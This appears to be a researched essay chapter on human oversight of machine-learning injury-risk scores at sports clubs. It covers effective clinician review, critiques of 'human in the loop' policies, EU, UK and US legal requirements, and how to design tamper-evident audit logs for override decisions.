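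Impact measurements have a margin of error. World Rugby's *Instrumented Mouthguards Specification* requires at least 80% of a device's laboratory measurements to be within 20% of the true value, so an approved device could record a 70 g impact as 77 g. This is a good reason not to treat one reading as an established fact in a player's file years later, but it doesn't justify delaying an assessment during a match, when a doctor can examine the player at once.

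The immediate effect of a player's challenge should depend on its direction. If a player with a green tile says she feels unwell, that should be enough to stop her training until somebody has examined her. If she disputes an amber tile, the restriction should stay in place during the review, but the club must answer before it picks the team, so that a decision in her favour doesn't come too late for her to play.

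The right to contest a score also has to cover uses that no doctor controls. World Rugby promises that an outlier flag won't affect selection, but a coach who has seen a player's count may remember it when the club discusses his contract. An academy player released at 18 after a season of amber tiles may never learn that they counted against him. The club should tell him whether anyone used the scores in the decision and let him reply before it is final.

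## What human oversight requires

A club can allow only its doctor to make medical overrides and still have nobody overseeing the dashboard. Suppose the scores for 25 players arrive at 8:30, the coach needs the training groups by 9:00, and the software won't release the groups until the doctor has approved each score. The doctor clicks "approve" 25 times between two phone calls, without reviewing the scores. The file shows that a clinician reviewed every player, but the groups are the same ones the software would have produced alone.

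Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, question, override or stop an automated system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when it creates a risk. The framework came from a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. It counts oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The doctor's 25 clicks did not meet that standard because they could not have prevented anything.

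### Telling oversight from a signature

A doctor's approval adds nothing if the training groups would always be the same without the doctor. A long run of approvals doesn't prove this, because a doctor who has accepted 1,000 scores in a row may have been inattentive or may have had no good reason to object. A quota of overrides would be a worse test, since the doctor could meet it by disagreeing at random.

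A club can learn more by planting errors in old score sheets. The sports scientist could take 40 sheets, corrupt the inputs in ten (for example, by replacing a week's training with zeros) and ask the doctor to review all 40 at the usual speed. If the doctor finds eight of the ten errors and wrongly queries two other sheets, the review is useful. If the doctor finds only one error, either the doctor's reviewing or the screen needs to improve. The exercise can't test how well the doctor would use information missing from the dashboard, such as a fever.

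Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can work. In the first, a person takes over when the system reaches its limits, as when a doctor suspends a feverish player's score. In the second, the person detects individual errors. In the third, the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to leave good scores in place as well as correct bad ones. Most of the bail judges described earlier failed at this. A club can reasonably expect its doctor to take over when a player is ill and to catch some faulty data, but it has no evidence yet that its doctor and its model together do better than either alone.

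### Five conditions for a club doctor

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an overseer can reduce risk only if they are able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, are in a fit state to act and want to do the job properly. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary with an overlapping list: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. For a club doctor, these conditions amount to authority, relevant information, time, competence and freedom from penalty. Oversight may fail if the doctor lacks any one of them.

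The doctor's override has to reach the coach in time to affect training. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* warns of "pseudo-options", controls that seem to give an overseer influence but make no difference. If the coach fixes the groups at 8:40 and the doctor's overrides appear on the coach's app at 9:15, the override button is a pseudo-option. Someone on duty also needs the power to suspend the whole model, for example when data from new GPS units causes it to rate half the squad amber.

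The doctor also needs to see more than the colours. According to Gaube and colleagues, meeting this condition requires the overseer to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. For the striker whose national team sent no training data, the screen has to mark the week as missing data, and the doctor has to know that the software records zeros for both missing data and rest.

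Time is the easiest condition to check. A doctor with thirty minutes to review 25 scores has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to read a score but not to examine a player. In the squad described earlier, the model raised five or six flags a week, and examining those players for ten minutes each would take the doctor nearly an hour. The club could start earlier, let a physiotherapist do some of the examinations, or set a higher threshold and accept more missed injuries.

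The doctor should set aside a few minutes to check every player's data for gaps and ask who feels unwell, because 12 of that squad's 40 injuries followed a green tile, and missing data can turn a tile green. Looking only at the flagged players would save time, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* lists such preselection among the things that can help an overseer, but it would miss these cases.

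Clubs may also be tempted to use the time the dashboard saves to give doctors more players. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that gives its doctors more patients because checking a machine's suggestions takes less time than a full assessment. The doctors end up accepting whatever the machine suggests. A club would do much the same if it asked one doctor to cover the men's, women's and academy squads because the dashboard already does the screening. The doctor would have 75 scores to review in the same half-hour, which leaves 24 seconds for each.

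A doctor overseeing a risk model needs to understand the tool as well as the medicine. That includes knowing the club's threshold, roughly how many flags precede an injury, and whose data the developers used, but not how to build the model. *Building smarter surveillance* (Mayolo, Blashinsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have tested most such tools on elite adult men, which matters to anyone reviewing an academy squad. It also reports that consumer sleep trackers misjudge total sleep by 8% to 17% on average, or about 40 to 80 minutes in an eight-hour night. A doctor who knows this will give little weight to a player's apparent loss of half an hour's sleep.

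Finally, the doctor must be able to override a score without being punished for it. A doctor whose contract is up in June may hesitate to keep the top scorer out of a derby in May. Rugby reduces this conflict by using an independent match-day doctor, but few clubs could afford one for daily training. They can at least keep the coach out of decisions about the doctor's pay and contract. The club should still be able to ask why the doctor cancelled a flag, and to act if the doctor was careless.

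### Failures that no single review can show

Even a doctor who meets all five conditions can't detect some faults by looking at one score at a time. Suppose a model gives the women's squad an average weekly risk of 6% when the true figure is 9%. Among 25 players, it would predict 1.5 injuries a week instead of 2.25, a difference nobody would notice. Over 1,000 player-weeks, it would predict 60 instead of 90. *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in the Lancet, makes the related criticism that hospital AI systems that rely on a single reviewer can miss harms to particular groups of patients.

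Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, someone can correct or stop a single output, as the doctor does before training. In systemic oversight, someone looks at results across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. A club might give that job to an analyst who compares scores with injuries every few months. Compliance oversight means enforcing the law and the supplier's contract, and is best done by someone outside the performance staff. One person can have more than one role, but the club has to assign each role explicitly.

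The framework includes a template for recording who monitors what and what action they can take. Its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two official overseers might each leave the checking to the other. A club doctor and a sports scientist could easily do the same with checks for missing data. The trials show that the template helps people think through their oversight arrangements. They did not measure whether it reduces harm, so a club can reasonably use it as a checklist but should not assume it prevents harm.

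### Green's case against oversight policies

Some critics doubt that better arrangements would be enough. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that people keep their discretion, and some require human oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight that all these policies call for.

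The evidence suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Automation bias can persist even when people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output, and people who do depart from an algorithm often choose the wrong cases. Green cites London police who judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Because oversight doesn't reliably catch errors, Green argues, requiring it makes flawed tools look safe. An agency that would otherwise have to defend its algorithm can point to the person who checks it. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for a system they did not choose or design.

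Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. Green objects that a warning doesn't make an unreliable score reliable. The court also upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score may only inform decisions a judge would have made anyway, there is no reason to use it.

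A supplier in sport could use the same evasion by advertising its model's accuracy to win a contract and then, after a missed injury, pointing out that the doctor made the final decision. Green reports that Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision while also defending it as a mere "second opinion".

Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and win approval after public review. If the algorithm is inaccurate or ignores something essential, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

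This last step works better for common omissions than for rare ones. A club whose model omits illness can add a question about fever, but it can't add a field for every broken-leg case, and one missing fact is a poor reason to give up a useful model. Much of the evidence Green cites also comes from people who weighed the same facts the algorithm used, so it is less informative about people who have facts the algorithm lacks.

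Another reply is that oversight works only under some conditions. Green acknowledges that the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who could open the original records, overrode many mistaken scores. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* treats effectiveness as a matter of degree that depends on such conditions. This is a good answer to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all, but it doesn't justify a policy that requires a human reviewer without providing any of these conditions. Green's demand for evidence from the particular setting therefore still applies, and a club can meet part of it with the planted errors described above.

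Green supports the second step, that oversight makes flawed tools acceptable, with examples rather than a measurement. Nobody has counted the tools that institutions would have rejected if they couldn't promise human review. Australia's aged-care dispute partly fits the argument. After the government removed the override, a Senate committee and the Ombudsman examined the system closely, whereas assessors with an override might have quietly corrected its mistakes for years. But in the meantime, people had to live on the wrong level of funding, and Green doesn't recommend leaving decisions to an algorithm.

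### The clinician in the loop

Doctors have begun to make a similar complaint about their own role. Toro-Tobon, writing for the BMJ's Future Health, notes that American and European authorities and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This "clinician in the loop" approach, which comes from engineering, assumes that people who are already short of time can care for patients and also detect errors in systems whose workings they can't see. Toro-Tobon objects mainly that it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

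The objection applies especially to risk scores. According to Toro-Tobon, emergency departments often use locally developed scores that no regulator has checked, so the clinician may be the only safeguard. Many clubs are in the same position. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, likewise argues that giving physicians final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports Price's point that rushed care, which leaves little room for careful oversight, is most common where funding is lowest. A small club with a part-time doctor would have the same problem.

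Giorgetti and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the legal blame for a machine's mistakes. A doctor could be held responsible for an error caused more by the supplier's design or the hospital's timetable than by the doctor. They argue that courts should consider how much real control the doctor had. A club can reduce the unfairness in advance by recording who chose the model, who set the threshold and how much time the doctor had.

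The opposite criticism is that human review can make a good system worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, though these tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. No injury model has shown comparable skill, so the finding gives a club no reason to remove its doctor. It does suggest that the doctor should spend the half-hour on examinations, symptoms and missing data rather than on second-guessing 25 scores.

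Neither criticism is a reason to take away the override. A doctor may be generally poor at spotting bad scores but still be the only person who knows that the full-back has a fever. The model still needs testing, though, even when a doctor oversees its use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these conditions legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops or sells a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets people oversee it. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The oversight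 measures should be in proportion to the risk.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, such as a hospital or club, to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*).

Together the two articles cover authority, information and competence fairly well. Neither mentions time, though it might count as "support", so a club could formally comply by assigning a trained doctor who has 24 seconds per score. Neither article protects an overseer from reprisals. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias also offers less protection than it appears to, given the evidence that general warnings do little to prevent the bias.

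These duties are not yet binding. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Hospital guidance that still gives August 2026 as the deadline, including that of Dennstädt and colleagues, is out of date on this point.

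A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a stricter rule applies to systems that public authorities use. The oversight rules may therefore never apply to an established dashboard that a club buys in 2027. Suppliers and regulators could well disagree about whether refitting a model each season is a significant change.

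The amendment also softened a general duty that already applies. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), organisations no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI, but must take measures to develop their knowledge. The separate duty to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

### Whether an injury dashboard is high-risk

No published ruling appears to settle how the Act applies to injury dashboards, and the answer depends on what the tool does and what the club uses it for.

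| Tool and use | Likely position | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| A workload ratio with a fixed formula and threshold | Probably not an AI system | Never |
| A machine-learning score that amateurs consult for themselves | Probably not high-risk | Never, unless its purpose changes |
| A machine-learning tool sold to diagnose injuries or guide treatment | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification | 2 August 2028 |
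| A machine-learning score used to evaluate professional players or decide their contracts | Probably high-risk as an employment tool | 2 December 2027 |

Under the Act, a system counts as AI only if it infers how to produce its output. The Act therefore covers a random forest fitted to past injuries, but probably not a dashboard that shows only the workload ratio, which is simple arithmetic.

Dennstädt and colleagues point out that whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. The definition in European device law covers software for predicting and preventing disease, but for injuries it lists only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. A supplier could therefore argue that a tool for predicting hamstring strains in healthy players is not a medical device. The argument would be much weaker for a tool intended to detect infections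 or guide an injured player's rehabilitation.

The rules for medical devices may change again. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a mechanism, agreed in May, for limiting the AI Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones. The human oversight requirement should still apply, because *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* finds no specific oversight requirement in device law. A separate bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would revise the list that connects the two sets of rules.

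The employment route is more likely to apply to professional clubs, because their players are usually employees. The listed uses include monitoring and evaluating workers, allocating tasks and deciding on promotion or dismissal. A club that consults injury scores before renewing a contract is using them for one of these purposes. A score that only the medical staff see, and use only to decide whom to examine, is harder to classify, because the supplier could argue that it monitors health rather than performance. That argument is weaker if the coach also sees the scores and uses them to pick the team.

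If a club uses a product sold for injury prevention to make contract decisions, it may legally count as the provider of a high-risk system and take on the much heavier duties of a developer. This gives clubs a legal reason, as well as a medical one, to keep injury scores out of contract talks.

### Decisions made solely by machine

Whether or not the AI Act applies, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but the rules are stricter for health data. Releasing an academy player because of his scores is almost certainly significant enough to count, though easing one training session probably isn't.

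Green considers the rule easy to avoid because, read literally, it exempts any decision that involves a human. This gives employers an incentive to add a person who approves whatever the software recommends. Some official guidance tries to prevent this by treating a decision as automated if the reviewer accepts the software's recommendations too often. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the European Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a club might breach the rule if its coach always follows the dashboard's colours, even though the coach officially decides.

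People who face an automated decision can usually ask for human intervention. Green objects that they have to ask after the harm has happened, and that many don't know how to do so.

Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025 but kept the restriction for significant decisions that use health data. The law there now also treats a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, so the doctor's 25 clicks would offer a British club little protection.

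### The American test for decision-support software

American federal law treats the clinician's review mainly as a reason to leave software unregulated. Since 2016, software that helps clinicians make decisions has not counted as a medical device if it meets four conditions, so it does not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must not analyse medical images or signals from a device, must work with medical information, and must support recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

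The FDA's 2022 guidance on applying these conditions excluded most software that gave a risk score for a specific medical condition or supported urgent decisions, which left many hospital sepsis tools subject to device rules. A January 2026 revision is more permissive. Under it, the FDA does not enforce the device rules for some software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

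An injury dashboard could fail the test in several ways. A model that processes raw heart signals from a wearable may not meet the first condition, and the dashboard's user may be a coach, who is not a health professional. A black-box score with no list of inputs gives the doctor nothing to review. But failing the test doesn't automatically make a dashboard a medical device. A supplier can still say that its product is for fitness and performance and has no medical purpose.

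The FDA's approach is open to Green's objection. The FDA exempts a tool from prior review because a clinician could check the reasoning, but it doesn't require anyone to show that clinicians have the time to check it or can do so well.

A few states require human review by law, though none of these laws was written for injury dashboards. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes a Texas law that lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they tell their patients and review all the records the AI creates. Before a health insurer in Arizona denies a claim as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review it individually and use independent judgement. An Illinois law on psychotherapy prohibits therapists from using AI to generate treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

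### The Right to Override Act

A bill in Congress would go further and protect the person who disagrees with the software. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (2025) in the Senate in October 2025. According to MeriTalk, Markey said that some nurses cannot override clinical software without permission. LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) shows no progress since the Senate referred the bill to a committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

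The bill would require employers to let health professionals override an AI output promptly when they judge it appropriate for the patient. Employers would have to train staff in how the tool works, where it may be biased, and when and how to override it. They would also need a committee that meets at least every three months and has at least as many ordinary staff as managers. The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the output, so it would protect clinicians even if they gave no reason and made no record.

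The bill would bar employers from punishing a clinician for a proper override. Punishment includes dismissal, a poor performance review, a worse schedule or a missed promotion. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations, and the clinician could also sue. The European rules lack this protection from punishment. The bill would not protect clinicians from malpractice claims over care they provide after an override, so a doctor who wrongly cancelled a warning could lose a malpractice suit even if the bill protected their job.

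The bill would probably cover a professional sports club, because it applies to any business that employs licensed health professionals. It would protect the team doctor and physiotherapist, but would protect the coach and sports scientist only if they held a health licence. The bill sets no minimum time for reviewing a score, so a club could grant the right to override and still allow only 72 seconds per score.

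The bill's most contentious provision concerns override data, meaning any record of whether clinicians followed the software. Employers would have to prohibit sharing this data about an identifiable person or a group small enough that its members could be identified. There are exceptions for explaining a decision to a patient and for legal proceedings, and employers could still review how well the software performs. The restriction would make it harder for a manager to rank doctors by how often they follow the software. But the bill doesn't define "sharing", and it could prevent a senior doctor from seeing that one colleague's overrides regularly end badly.

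Reporting results for a whole department could partly avoid the problem at a large hospital, but not at a club with one doctor and two physiotherapists, where anyone who saw the figures would know whose decisions they were.

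## What the audit log should record

A club with one doctor can't make its override records anonymous, but it can decide what they contain and who reads them. Dashboards often keep more than one record, and staff may call all of them "the log".

### Three different records

The full-back who had a fever might ask in January why he missed a week of training in November. The access log lists who opened his file and when, including the coach, who looked at his tile at 8:47 on the Monday. The system log holds the model's inputs and outputs, including his resting heart rate of 66 and a score of 7%. The override record shows that the team doctor suspended that score because the player was ill.

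If the full-back saw only the system log, he would conclude that the club should have let him train, since 7% is below its threshold of 8%. If he saw only the override record, he couldn't tell what the doctor had disagreed with. Only the access log could show that someone in the recruitment department had read about his illness, though it would not explain the decision.

To review decisions later, a club needs the system log and the override record together, with the same entry number in both. It should keep the access log separately, because the person who checks it is looking for snooping rather than poor decisions.

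Engineers' guidance concentrates on the system log. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging every prediction and giving each data set and training run its own identifier, so that a developer can trace an odd score back to the data behind it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and software decide together. It proposes also recording when authority passes from one party to another, whether anyone exercised oversight, and who made the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and a real dispute between Air Canada and a customer, so there is no evidence yet that such records improve decisions. The gap it describes is still real, because if a doctor approves 25 scores in a few seconds, the system log will record the scores accurately but not how the doctor reviewed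 them.

### A complete entry

The doctor's entry for the full-back on Monday 2 November might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 412 | Whether an entry is missing from the sequence |
| Player | Player 14 | Whose score it was |
| Model version | Injury model 3.2 | Which model to test if the score looks wrong |
| Inputs as seen at 07:40 | Resting heart rate 66; week's load 2,000; sleep 6 h 10 min; wellness answers missing | What the dashboard could have told the doctor |
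| Original score and threshold | 7%; flag at 8% | Whether there was a flag, and how close the score was |
| Recommended action | Train as normal | What would probably have happened without the override |
| Kind of override | Score suspended | Whether the doctor rejected the score or only the advice |
| Direction | Upward | Whether the override made the club more or less cautious |
| Reason code | Illness | How often staff use this ground |
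| Free text | "Temp 37.8 at home, aching since last night" | Whether the facts support the code |
| Person and role | User 07, team doctor | Whether this person had the authority |
| Time of decision and of entry | 08:05; 08:12 | Whether the doctor gave the reason before knowing the outcome |
| Expiry | Review due 4 November, 09:00; stays suspended until a doctor restores it | Whether the override outlasted its reason |
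| Action taken | Stayed at home, no training | Whether the decision took effect |
| Reviewer | None yet | Whether anyone has checked the decision |

The model version matters because suppliers change their models. The French athletics researchers refitted theirs every week, so identical answers could produce different risks a week apart. A club may not know about a change. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a paper based on discussions with hospitals, developers and regulators, advises hospitals to require suppliers to point out any new version that might affect safety.

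The log should store a copy of the inputs rather than a link to the player's current data. Suppose the doctor suspended the striker's score on Monday because her national team had not sent her training figures, and the sports scientist enters them when they arrive on Friday. A reviewer who follows a link will see a full week of training and wonder why the doctor suspended the score. A copy would show the zeros the doctor saw, and it should distinguish true zeros from blanks that the software filled with zero.

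The log should have a separate field for the action taken, because a decision isn't always carried out. If the coach set the training groups before the doctor's override to rest a player appeared, the player may have trained anyway. Without this field, someone who later compared overrides with injuries would count him as rested. The software can often fill it in from the day's GPS data.

The audit log should record both the time of the decision and the time of the entry, so that a reviewer can tell whether hindsight could have influenced the written reason. A doctor who decides by phone at 8:05 and writes the reason at noon has done nothing wrong, but by noon the doctor may know that the player pulled a muscle in the warm-up. A reviewer should give more weight to a reason written before anyone knew the result.

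### Logging the scores that staff followed

If a club logs only its overrides, it can't tell what share of flags the doctor cancelled. A log of 40 cancelled flags could mean the doctor cancelled 40 of 50 or 40 of 220. The club also can't compare the cancelled flags with the ones the doctor left alone, as in the earlier example.

The log should also separate scores that someone reviewed and followed from scores that nobody opened. Both lead to the same training session, but only the first involved a judgement. The software can distinguish them by recording when the doctor opens the detailed view, though an open screen doesn't prove that anyone read it. Asking the doctor to click "agree" on every score would be worse, because it would bring back the 25 empty approvals.

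Logging everything takes little storage. A squad of 25 players, each scored once a day, produces 7,000 scores in a 40-week season, which would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.

### Correcting an entry without erasing it

On Monday evening the doctor notices a mistake. The full-back's temperature was 38.7°C, and the entry says 37.8. The doctor should leave entry 412 as it is and add another:

| Field | Entry |
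|---|---|
| Entry number | 419 |
| Corrects | Entry 412, free text |
| Original text | "Temp 37.8 at home" |
| Corrected text | "Temp 38.7 at home" |
| Reason | Digits swapped when typing |
| Effect on the decision | None |
| Person and time | User 07, team doctor; 2 November, 18:30 |

The dashboard can display the corrected temperature, with a mark to show that an earlier version exists. If the full-back became seriously ill and his family asked what the doctor had known, the doctor could easily explain a recorded typing error, whereas an unrecorded change would look like a cover-up even if it made the record more accurate.

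Doctors should log new information as a new entry, not as a correction to an earlier one. If a doctor records "illness" as the reason for an override on Monday and a test on Wednesday shows influenza, the doctor should add the test result and leave Monday's reason as it is. Changing it to "influenza" would make Monday's decision look better informed than it was.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

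In append-only storage, users can add entries but can't change or delete them, so a coach or doctor can't revise the record through the dashboard. Server administrators may still be able to, because they can often edit the underlying files.

A hash chain makes changes to log entries easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and a small change gives a different one. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous entry's code.

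A toy version can use the scores alone, with a starting code of 0. Each entry's code is calculated by multiplying the previous code by 31, adding the new score, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Entry | Original score | Original code | Code after changing the first score to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 86 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 | 55 | 3 |

If someone changes the first score from 12 to 7 and leaves the codes alone, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 7 instead of the recorded 12. If the forger also replaces the first code, the second will no longer match, so they would have to replace every code to the end of the log. The toy version has only 97 possible codes, so a forger could easily find a false entry with the same code as the original. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10^77 possible codes, and there is no known practical way to find two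 texts with the same one.

Someone who controls the server could still recalculate every code after the change, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The club can guard against both by sending the latest code every night to someone outside its control, such as the players' union. The union learns nothing about anyone's health from the code. But if someone later alters Monday's entries, the recalculated code will differ from the one the union received on Monday night.

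Even then, the chain can't show that an entry was true when somebody made it. If a coach persuades the doctor to record a healthy striker as ill, the chain will preserve the false entry. It also can't show a decision that two people made in a corridor and never entered, or which of three physiotherapists sharing a login cancelled a flag. If the computer's clock is wrong, the recorded times will be wrong too.

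A log that someone could have altered unnoticed can still be useful as evidence if other evidence supports it, such as a text message from the doctor to the coach at 8:10. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is developing a way to sign logs cryptographically, goes too far in arguing that such a log has no value as evidence. Individual logins and a nightly code sent outside the club are probably enough. A club would gain more from checking whether the entries are true than from stronger cryptography.

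Permanent records can also conflict with a player's right to have health data deleted when the club no longer has a lawful reason to keep it. Deleting an entry from the middle of a chain breaks it, so the software should keep the free text in the medical record and put only its hash in the chain. The text can then be deleted without breaking the chain. Because anyone could hash a list of common illnesses and look for a match, the software should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and delete that string along with the text.

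### Reason codes and what they are worth

Reason codes let a club count the reasons for its overrides without reading hundreds of notes. A short list could follow the reasons discussed earlier: illness, new injury or symptom, wrong or missing data, player unlike those the model was built on, change of equipment or surface, score meant for a different question, risk accepted for this match, and other. "Clinical judgement" should not be on the list, because it would record only that somebody overrode the score.

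When doctors override hospital drug alerts, a reviewer learns little from a common reason such as "will monitor" alone. The expert reviews described earlier judged whether overrides were appropriate but didn't measure how many of the stated reasons were true. A doctor may be right to prescribe a drug but click whichever reason is at the top of the list, or may give a true reason that doesn't justify the prescription. A club therefore can't use those reviews to estimate how often its own reason codes are wrong and has to check them itself.

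A club can check whether staff choose override reasons carefully by changing the order of the list from month to month. If "wrong or missing data" accounts for half of all overrides when it is listed first and a tenth when it is listed fifth, people are probably clicking without reading. The club can also ask a clinician to compare ten "illness" entries with the medical record. If the record shows no temperature, symptom or examination to support four of them, the club shouldn't use the code to estimate how often its players are ill.

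The labelling experiment mentioned earlier suggests that making people write more would discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. If a doctor has 72 seconds per player, spending two minutes justifying an override uses up the time for more than one other player.

Doctors will also record reasons less accurately if some codes take more work than others. If "risk accepted for this match" requires a paragraph and "illness" requires nothing, doctors will sometimes choose "illness" to avoid the writing, and the log will overstate how often players are ill before important matches. Requiring one code and one short sentence for every override would avoid that. The software should fill in every field it already has data for, which is most of the fields in entry 412.

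Staff also need a way to flag a score that looks odd but doesn't justify an override. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for hospital AI tools. A thumbs-down doesn't include a reason, so it is useful only if somebody follows it up. But several in one morning could alert staff to a faulty batch of GPS units before anyone has written a report.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

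Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it after its sale and during use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified the results.

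A literal reading of Article 12 would let the supplier of a high-risk injury dashboard provide a log with no record of the doctor. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads it more strictly, but the duty isn't yet in force, so the stricter reading remains an argument. A club would be unwise to rely on the literal reading, because it will separately have to assign competent people to oversee the system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove that anyone is overseeing it. It lists better evidence: a named reviewer, their authority, what prompts them to intervene, whom they turn to, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

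Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the system. These duties will start with the oversight rules, in December 2027 or August 2028.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a sports club. A 40-week season lasts about nine months, so a club that deleted entries after six months would lose August's in February, before it could review the season. It could reasonably keep the log until it has reviewed the season and tested the next version of the model, and longer where legal claims are possible. However, data protection law does not allow a club to keep identifiable health data longer than it needs to.

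Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the dashboard runs on the supplier's servers, the club may control little of the log and could lose it when changing supplier. Its contract should therefore let it export the full log in a usable form.

The contract also matters because the exemption for systems already on the market covers the logging rules too. According to the law firm Cooley, the exemption extends to unchanged units of the same type and model that the supplier sells later. A club that buys an established dashboard in 2029 may therefore get one that was never subject to those rules.

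Logging duties for medical devices may also shrink under the mechanism described earlier for avoiding overlap with device law. The amendment, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to set the limits, which can affect Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. A hospital could therefore still have to keep logs that its supplier was partly excused from producing, although product law would have to offer equivalent protection.

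### American rules and the 2026 change

The security rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and other covered organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. It doesn't require them to record why a clinician rejected a risk score. HIPAA also excludes health information in an employer's employment records, so it may not apply to everything on a professional club's dashboard.

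A separate federal programme certifies software for electronic health records, and hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that 99% of hospitals had a certified system in 2024. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the programme, published a rule on 28 October 2026 that loosens the certification requirements. The rule takes effect on 28 December, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January.

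ONC's draft rule went much further and would have removed all 13 privacy and security criteria, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Mondaq reports that these included the criterion on audit reports. The American Hospital Association objected that the removal could shift risk and cost from software developers to hospitals. ONC kept the criteria, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that the agency plans to reconsider its approach to them in later rules.

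The final rule also keeps the requirement closest to an override record. Certified software must be able to collect users' feedback on "evidence-based" decision support, such as a warning about a recorded allergy. *Feedback Sections*, documentation from the supplier Health Samurai, lists the fields as the intervention, the action taken, the user's feedback, the user, the date and the location. There is no field for a score, a threshold, the inputs or the model version.

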